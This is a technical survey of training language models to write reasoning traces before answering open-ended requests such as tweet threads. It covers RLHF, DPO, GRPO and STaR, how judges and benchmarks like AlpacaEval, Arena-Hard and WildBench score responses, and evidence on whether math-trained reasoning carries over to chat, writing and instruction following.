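# Training Language Models to Reason Before Answering Open-Ended Requests

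## Reasoning traces, rewards and the problem of open-ended requests

Many current large language models write out a long stretch of reasoning before answering. They learned to do this mainly through training on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the result. But people also ask chatbots for emails, holiday plans, short stories and advice, where many different replies could be good. Since about 2024, researchers have tested whether the same kind of training also improves replies to these requests.

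A user might ask for a thread of six tweets about the opening of a neighbourhood library, written in plain language, with no hashtags, fewer than 280 characters per tweet, and the opening hours in the last one. Before answering, a model might list these constraints, decide which point goes in each tweet, write a draft, and remove a hashtag it finds in the fourth tweet. The user would see only the six finished tweets. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, report much the same sequence from a model they trained. Given a request for a tweet thread, it set out the constraints, planned the order of the tweets, went through a checklist and noted repairs.

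The working text is called the reasoning trace, or trace, and the six tweets are the response. In formulas, the request is $x$, the trace is $z$ and the response is $y$. A thinking model writes $z$ before $y$, while a direct model writes only $y$. An open-ended request is one that many different responses can satisfy and that no rule or answer key can fully grade. For example, a short program can count the characters in the library thread and search it for hashtags, but it cannot measure whether anyone would want to read the thread.

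*Thinking LLMs* (2024) points out that a model uses the same amount of computation for each token, so a direct model can do only a fixed amount before the first word of its response, however hard the request. One reason to expect a trace to help is that it lets the model do more computation before responding. The trace also gives the model a written plan or draft to use when it writes the response.

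### Learning from examples, preferences and answers

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$ over outputs, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. A reward is a numerical score for the quality of an output. It may come from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences between responses to score them. It may also come from a judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade a response or choose between two.

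Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward. It trains the model to reproduce example outputs by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y)}\,\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x),$$

which makes the tokens of each example more probable. For a thinking model the examples must include traces, and somebody has to supply them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such a model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. After SFT, developers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit a reward model $r$ to the choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Under this model, if one response scores one point higher than the other, people pick it about 73%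 of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check: a program compares the final answer with a known correct one, $y^*$, or runs the code against tests. Bhaskar and colleagues set out the two objectives in parallel. For RLHF:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;r(x,y)$$

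For RLVR:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so RLVR maximises the expected share of correct answers. The formulas differ in where the reward comes from and whether a trace precedes the response. These choices can be made independently. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), has the model write a trace and uses a reward model to score its response.

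In RLVR, the policy samples the trace $z$, but the reward does not depend on it. Training still changes the trace, because the update acts on $\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$, the log-probability of the trace plus that of the response given the trace. When an output ends in a correct answer, the update reinforces all of its tokens, including any wrong or irrelevant steps in the trace.

In practice RLHF also subtracts a penalty from the reward, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy (normally the SFT model). Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses. RLVR can sometimes omit it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with correctness as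 the only reward, drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the RLHF objective with neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. The penalised objective has a known optimum: the reference policy, reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that relation to express the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a chosen output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$:

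$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, with extra weight on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. With a thinking model, each output in the pair can include both a trace and a response, as in Thought Preference Optimization, the method used in *Thinking LLMs*.

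Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works with more than two outputs. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average as the expectation. Output $i$ has the advantage

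$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores four versions of the library thread at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update raises the probability of every token in the 0.8 output, including the reasoning trace, and lowers the probability of every token in the 0.2 output. A clipping rule curbs how far the policy moves in one update.

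An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that tiny differences in a reward model's scores can weigh as much as large ones. Scores of 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68, for example, produce exactly the same advantages as the four above. Some descriptions of GRPO, including the summary by Bhaskar and colleagues, subtract the mean but omit the division. With right-or-wrong rewards, one correct answer among four gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, there is nothing to compare, so *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

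### From scratchpads to verifiable rewards

The idea of having a model write before it answers predates the use of these algorithms to train it. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and only then states 86. The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily as they got larger. Scratchpads also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. The drawback was that somebody had to design the steps for each new task.

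In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without any training. They put eight examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the solve rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models, though models well below 100 billion parameters did not benefit. In two control experiments, the model either wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning or gave its answer before the reasoning. In both cases, performance was about the same as with no reasoning, so the gain came from the content of the intermediate text and its position before the answer.

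The step from prompting to self-training came with Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Prompt a model with a few worked examples and let it write a trace and an answer for every question in a dataset.
2. Keep the outputs whose answer is correct.
3. For the failures, supply the correct answer as a hint, ask for a trace that leads to it, and keep the successful attempts with the hint removed.
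4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model.

The fine-tuning step is ordinary SFT on the trace and answer together, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) also describes it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a six-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a model thirty times its size scored 73.0%.

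Zelikman and colleagues noted that their filter approximates reinforcement learning to maximize the probability of a correct answer, which is the RLVR objective. The main practical difference is that STaR's filter discards traces that end in a wrong answer, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Both assume, as Zelikman and colleagues state openly, that traces that lead to correct answers are better than traces that do not. But on a question with five options, a blind guess passes the filter one time in five. The assumption is safer in mathematics, where guessing rarely works. RLVR had its great successes in mathematics and code, with models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

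### Why the recipe stalls

The library thread has no $y^*$. If a good writer's thread were used as the correct answer, practically every sample would fail the comparison, including excellent ones. All rewards in the group would be zero, so all advantages would be zero too, and the model would learn nothing. The lack of a single correct answer remains the obstacle today. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing and open-ended questions may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context and preference. Reward models and judges can score such outputs, but their scores are still proxies for what the developer wants.

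Models can't easily learn to reason about emails or stories by imitating people, because examples of that reasoning are scarce. *Thinking LLMs* notes that human writing often omits the thoughts behind it, and that post-training datasets typically contain only responses or preferences between responses. Collecting human thoughts would be expensive, and they might not suit a language model. Prompting a model to write a trace can also make its answers worse. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write down its thoughts first, its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 24.9% to 17.3%. The model had received heavy training in answering directly and none in using a trace.

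Older evidence supported the same conclusion. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting produced average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the averages were 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. The researchers declined to count this difference as a success because the chain also takes more computation. In their own tests on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the output.

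That meta-analysis is a poor guide to how trained reasoning traces affect open-ended requests, such as a request for a tweet thread. It measured the effect of prompting on models that mostly had not been trained to write long traces, and it drew chiefly on multiple-choice and short-answer tasks. The task closest to an open-ended request was BiGGen Bench, where models planned a free-form response and a judge saw only the response. The improvement there was mild. Sprague and colleagues called for work beyond prompting, including on models with heavier fine-tuning for chains of thought.

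Anyone who wants to train such a trace must first decide what a good one is. The literature contains several rival ideas:

- A good trace improves the response. *Thinking LLMs* takes this view: its judge never sees the trace, and a trace earns credit only through the response that follows it.
- A good trace makes a reference answer, meaning a response known or assumed to be good, easier to predict. Yang and colleagues list consistency with available references among the sources of reward for tasks without an exact check.
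- A good trace contains the right steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version of this in mathematics, with a reward model that scored each reasoning step. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that ended at or after it.
- A good trace really drives the response, so that a different trace would have led to a different response. Wei and colleagues probed this dependence when they moved the reasoning behind the answer.

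In mathematics these properties tend to go together. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had ended in correct answers and found sound reasoning in 48; the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. The properties need not go together when the model writes a tweet thread. The trace may contain a flawless checklist that the model then ignores in its response. It may steer the model towards one reference thread and away from others that are just as good. It may also contribute nothing to a good thread, because the model would have written the same six tweets without it.

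## How open-ended responses are scored

Finding out whether a trace improved the library thread requires scoring the thread. A language model can judge responses, a program can check them against explicit rules, or people can read and score them. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort judging schemes by how finely they divide quality. Holistic schemes produce one overall verdict, analytic schemes score several dimensions separately, and atomic schemes break quality into a set of yes-or-no questions.

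### Win rates against a fixed reference

AlpacaEval 2 is a holistic benchmark. For each instruction, the judge receives the tested model's response and a response from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, written as a percentage. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 on four instructions would give a win rate of 55%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself (Dubois et al., 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

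Arena-Hard also compares each response with one from a fixed baseline, but it uses harder prompts. The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Arena prompts, had a language model rate each one on seven qualities, such as specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy, and kept 500. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate with a confidence interval.

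This selection matters for open-ended requests. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high on the seven qualities, while a cluster of prompts about flirty texting scored low. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *WildBench* that coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard, so a thinking model could score higher on it just by writing better code.

### Checklists and criteria

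Lin and colleagues built WildBench from requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted a checklist of five to ten questions for each request, and people reviewed the checklists. For the library thread, the questions might include whether it has six tweets and whether the last one gives the opening hours. The judge works through the checklist, compares the response with a reference response, and gives one of five verdicts: much better (+100), slightly better (+50), a tie (0), slightly worse (−50) or much worse (−100). The score is the mean over all requests.

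Suppose a model's library thread is slightly better than the reference, its meal plan ties, its cover letter is slightly worse and its short story is much better. Its score is

$$\frac{50+0-50+100}{4}=25.$$

A model with two slight wins and two ties would also score 25, so the average doesn't show how consistent a model is. The score also depends heavily on the reference model. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama-2-70B-chat. The official leaderboard averages the three, which gives 35.7. Bhaskar and colleagues compare with GPT-4 only, so their WildBench scores cannot be compared directly with the official averages.

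WildBench also has a cheaper metric, WB-Score, which needs no reference. The judge grades one response from 1 to 10, and the benchmark subtracts 5 and doubles the result, so a 7 becomes 4.

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses an analytic scheme to score responses to 1,239 writing tasks from 100 subdomains, including tender proposals and novel continuations. For each task, a language model writes five criteria and describes the quality levels for each. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the average is the final score. To save money, Wu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter critic to do the scoring. They cap the critic's input at 2,048 tokens, although the tested models may write up to 16,000, so the input may omit the end of a long response.

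Creative Writing v3 tests fiction writing. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, a model writes three responses to each of 32 prompts, and a judge both grades them against a rubric (a list of criteria) and compares them in pairs with other models' work. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a relative score borrowed from chess. Reports don't always specify which score they use. For example, the LLM Stats leaderboard lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at about 1,722 and a Qwen3 model at 87.5, which cannot be on the same scale. Bhaskar and colleagues report the rubric grade, which ranges from 0 to 100.

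### Rule checks and human readers

IFEval and IFBench do not use a judge. Their prompts contain constraints that a program can check, such as "do not use commas" in IFEval or, more unusually, a requirement in IFBench to put three numbers in the 22nd sentence. The score is the rate of compliance, from 0 to 100. These checks are reliable but narrow, since a dull response passes if it meets the constraints. Scores can also fall while a judge's ratings rise. In one of Bhaskar and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from −7.0 to 50.4 on WildBench, which uses a judge, while its IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 57.1. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed such instructions.

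In a blind human ranking, people rank the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The results are often summarised as a mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 1 on four prompts average 0.71. With three models, random ranking gives 0.61, so a score that looks respectable may be close to chance. Small samples also make results imprecise. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about seven percentage points. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, collected over 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons for its Hemingway-bench. Its judges also scored eight qualities, including humour, coherence and how well a response met the user's implicit intent.

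Bhaskar and colleagues used these settings:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Grader | Scale | Score if equal to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4o | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 500 | GPT-4.1 | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Language model with checklist | −100 to 100 | 0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 96 story chapters | GPT-4.1 | 0 to 100 | No reference |
| IFEval | 541 | Program | 0 to 100 | No reference |
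| IFBench | 294 | Program | 0 to 100 | No reference |

### Known distortions and their corrections

Judges tend to prefer longer responses. Dubois and colleagues told the AlpacaEval baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary responses fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

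$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(a_m+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right)+b_m\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients $\phi_m$ and $b_m$ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero. For example, a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted 68% chance of winning if $\phi_m$ is 1 and the other terms cancel. Length control lowers this to 50%.

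With this correction, the range of 22.9% to 64.3% narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Terse models gained. For example, an older GPT-4 version, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The corrected score is still somewhat sensitive to length instructions, which moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) cautions that the regression can only separate length from quality if each model writes both short and long responses. If a thinking model always wrote at length, the estimate would be unreliable.

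WildBench applies a cruder remedy, turning a slight win into a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters. Verdicts of "much better" don't change. Lin and colleagues found that a threshold of 500 characters best matched human votes. If the winning library thread in the example above were 700 characters longer than the reference, its +50 would become 0 and the average would drop from 25 to 12.5.

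Judges also respond to formatting. Style control adds response length and the density of headers, bold text and lists as features in the Bradley–Terry model. Li and colleagues tested it by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detailed responses. This raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

Like judges, people favor longer, more formatted responses to some degree. When LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, controlled for length and formatting in human votes, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The correction estimates which response people or judges would prefer if both had similar length and formatting. Whether that is the better measure depends on the use, since a reader may have good reason to want a bulleted travel plan.

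Position bias is easier to handle. If a judge slightly favours whichever response comes first, judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, cancels out the bias. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead, which evens out the bias over many prompts but leaves noise in each judgment.

None of these corrections helps much when the judge and the reward model used in training favour the same qualities. Training can then raise the benchmark score even where readers see no improvement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that judges can also favour particular models, including themselves, and that these preferences differ from judge to judge and skew the rankings. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher, and Claude models lower, than human voters did. Combining its judgments with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced the bias.

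Evidence on how much the choice of judge matters is mixed. Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges on WildBench and got very similar results. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues measured how closely each judge's confident rankings of models matched those of human voters. GPT-4-Turbo scored 90.9% and Claude 3 Opus 66.7%, on a scale where 100% is perfect agreement. Judges may differ less on WildBench partly because its checklists give them all the same points to examine.

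### How often judges agree with people

Benchmark papers often report a correlation with Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval's correlation is 0.98 with length control and 0.94 without it. WildBench also reports 0.98, among the six strongest models in its comparison. These figures describe how well a benchmark ranks whole models, many of them far apart in quality. A test of thinking usually compares two versions of one model with small differences between them, so it is more useful to know how often a judge picks the same response as a person.

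Wu and colleagues compared model judgments with human ones on 300 WritingBench tasks, for which five trained annotators chose between two responses or declared a tie. With criteria written for each task, ChatGPT-4o agreed with the annotators 79% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87% and the small critic model 83%. With one fixed set of criteria for all tasks, agreement fell to 69% for ChatGPT-4o and 65% for Claude. With criteria that experts had written for each domain, it fell further, to 40% for ChatGPT-4o and 59% for Claude. This suggests that general standards for a domain, such as legal writing, are a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

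Model judges agree with people less often on fiction. The LitBench test set (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences on 73% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. On MT-Bench, an older set of 80 hand-written conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 with a specially trained rubric generator reached 83.7%, the highest figure listed for May 2026 in Wizwand's *Pairwise Evaluation on MT-Bench*. The same judge reached 81.7% without that training.

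Perfect agreement is not a realistic target. Wu and colleagues note that annotators' own tastes come into play when both responses are decent. But a judge's errors do affect the results. If a judge agrees with people a fraction $q$ of the time and errs at random, a true win rate $p$ shows up as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+(2q-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a judge matches human preferences 73% of the time, as in LitBench, a model that people prefer 60% of the time would appear to win 54.6% of the time. Random errors thus make a real benefit of thinking look smaller. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make thinking appear to help when it doesn't, and adding more prompts will not remove them.

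### What a fair test of thinking needs

A fair test starts by comparing a thinking model with a direct model that has the same base model, data, reward and algorithm. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a matching direct model for every thinking model. In their main runs with supervised fine-tuning, both kinds of model first learned from responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the researchers deleted the reasoning traces from the direct model's examples. In other runs, both kinds went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned pairs don't perfectly isolate the effect of thinking, because the direct model still learns from responses that Gemini wrote after a reasoning trace.

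Comparisons between finished products are much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues saw promise in reasoning for creative work partly because DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55 on WritingBench, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, scored 7.95. But the two models were trained differently, and in the same table OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 8.15 and ChatGPT-4o scored 8.16. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test by running Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. The model scored 71.8 out of 100 on WritingBench with thinking and 71.2 without. Because the weights were the same, the difference measures what the reasoning trace adds when the model writes a response, but not how well a model trained to answer directly from the start would have done.

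The grader should see only the response, not the reasoning trace. A grader that saw the trace might reward its length or accept a statement in it that the response meets every constraint. The trace would also reveal which model had reasoned before answering, so the comparison would no longer be blind. Length control is still needed without the trace, because training can also lengthen the response.

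Finally, the report should count the extra tokens. Generating a trace takes time and money, and a model that answers directly could use the same number of tokens to write several drafts and submit the best one. Win rates don't account for this. For example, the AlpacaEval leaderboard includes a system that picks the best of 16 samples, and its win rate is not adjusted for the 15 it discards. A matched comparison without a token count can show that thinking helps, but not that it is the best use of the computation.

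### Which benchmarks have aged

MT-Bench was already becoming less useful in 2024, when Li and colleagues found that it could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. The first version of Arena-Hard now leaves little room for improvement, since the top win rate listed on Wizwand, a site that collects reported results, is 98.1%. Its successor, Arena-Hard v2, has a separate creative-writing part, and the best scores Wizwand lists are 85.9 overall and 90.8 for creative writing. These figures come from different papers and possibly different judges, so they are only a rough guide.

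IFBench is a harder successor to IFEval. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 75.6 on IFEval and 23.8 on IFBench.

The reference responses in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are outdated. On AlpacaEval 2, an eight-billion-parameter thinking model trained by Bhaskar and colleagues scored 58.7, just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 58.1, but Claude was far ahead on Arena-Hard v2, by 39.3 to 22.9. Bhaskar and colleagues also suspected that beating GPT-4 by ever larger margins on WildBench was a poor measure of real progress, so they repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference. The same small model dropped from 50.4 to −15.8, and its non-thinking counterpart dropped from 42.0 to −27.5. The thinking model's lead grew from 8.4 to 11.7 points, so the old reference had understated it in this case.

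WritingBench remains in use, but scores near the top are close together. Liu and colleagues report 85.9 for GPT-5, 82.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.8 for their own eight-billion-parameter model. High scores do not require reinforcement learning or a reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on writing examples and raised its score from 7.43 to 8.46 out of 10, close to DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. Using only the better half of the examples added just 0.03, even though the critic that selected them also graded the benchmark.

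Live human voting stays useful longer because it compares new models with each other, not with a fixed reference that becomes outdated. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, was still adding models to its text leaderboard in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). But collecting thousands of votes for every experimental model is too expensive for most research, so studies of thinking still rely mainly on automatic judges.

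## How far reasoning learned on mathematics carries over

Training models to reason about mathematics and code has brought uneven and mostly small gains on open-ended requests, as measured by the benchmarks described above. Without further training on such requests, a model trained this way may not write a better library thread than an ordinary chat model. Reasoning also sometimes makes a model worse at following simple formatting rules.

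### Chat

Bhaskar and colleagues tested four open models that their developers had trained to reason, mainly on mathematics. The table compares them with ordinary instruction-tuned models that answer directly and come from the same two families.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
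| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |

All four score lower on WildBench than the ordinary model in their family. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned on verifiable problems does not generalise well to chat. That conclusion fits the WildBench scores, but the other results are less clear. OpenThinker2-7B beats Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 10.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, 7.5 on Arena-Hard v2 and 18.6 on creative writing.

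None of these pairs is a matched comparison, and the starting point also matters. SimpleRL-Zoo applied reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which scores between −66 and −68 on WildBench, depending on the prompt format. The mathematics-trained model scores about 70 points higher than that base model but 17 points lower than an ordinary chat model. Much of the gain probably comes from learning to answer requests at all, since a base model often just continues the text.

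Earlier training on mathematics also gave little advantage in later chat training. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained OpenThinker2-7B further on chat prompts, its WildBench score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, while a comparable run starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 46.3.

### Writing

In a pilot study for R2-Write, Liu and colleagues tested three pairs of models on two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench, and two mathematics benchmarks. One pair was the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one that thinks and one that answers directly. The thinking model scored 79.1 on WritingBench and the direct model 78.2, a relative gain of 1.2%. On AIME 25, a set of competition problems, the thinking model scored 73.9 and the direct model 24.6, a relative gain of 200%.

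Thinking helped much more on mathematics than on writing by any measure, though relative gains exaggerate the difference because the direct model started so low on AIME. On MATH 500, an easier set where the direct model already scored 88.2, thinking closed nearly four-fifths of the gap to a perfect score. On WritingBench, it closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score, or about 12% of the gap to GPT-5's score of 85.9.

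The other pairs gave similar results. Thinking raised the score of Qwen3-8B, which uses the same weights in both modes, by 0.3 points on HelloBench and 46.4 on AIME 25. DeepSeek-R1-0528 beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a separate model, by 0.2 points on WritingBench and 43.6 on AIME 25. The thinking model or mode scored higher in all six writing comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the kinds of thinking in each trace. Traces for mathematics contained a lot of verification, where the model checks a result, and backtracking, where it abandons a failed approach. These two patterns also contributed most to correct answers. Traces for writing consisted largely of subgoal setting, with almost no verification or backtracking. For the library thread, the model would decide which point goes in each tweet but wouldn't count the characters or throw out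 a weak draft.

Liu and colleagues argue that checking would also help with writing, because a draft can contain repetition, factual errors or a misreading of the request even without an answer key. This is plausible, but the pilot study cannot establish it, because mathematics and writing differ in many ways besides the content of the traces. A judge may also give little credit for a corrected error, in which case more checking would not raise the score. A better test is to train models to check their drafts, which Liu and colleagues went on to do.

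### Constraints under a prompt to reason

The results are less favorable to reasoning on rules that a program can check. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They used IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another, and a response that fails one constraint also fails every constraint that depends on it.

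On IFEval, 13 of 14 models lost accuracy when told to reason. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Only Mixtral-8x7B improved, from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench every model lost accuracy, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost less than a point.

Li and colleagues then read the responses and found that reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It did harm in two main ways. Some models focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit. Others added something intended to be helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. In the library thread, a model might plan six tweets and then add a seventh.

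They traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Let $C$ be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The constraint attention at step $t$ is the average over these tokens and all $L$ layers:

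$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(l,t)}$$

In most cases, attention to the constraints during the response was lower when a reasoning trace came first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger where reasoning had led the model to break a constraint than where it had helped.

The overall drop is weak evidence, because attention weights add up to 1 across all visible tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 200-token prompt, each token would get 0.005. After a 600-token trace, each would get 0.00125, even if the model used the constraints equally well. The measure also ignores attention to restatements of the constraints in the trace. The larger drop in failed cases is stronger evidence, but it is only a correlation.

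### Reasoning models and their parents

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined how training for mathematical reasoning affects how well a model follows instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, such as answering in lowercase letters or finishing with a fixed phrase. The main score is the share of prompts on which a response meets every constraint, whether or not it solves the problem. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, scored only 50.7%.

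Fu and colleagues also trained several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and compared each with its parent. The results for the 7B base model were:

| Training | All constraints met (%) | Average mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long traces | 7.9 | 23.1 |
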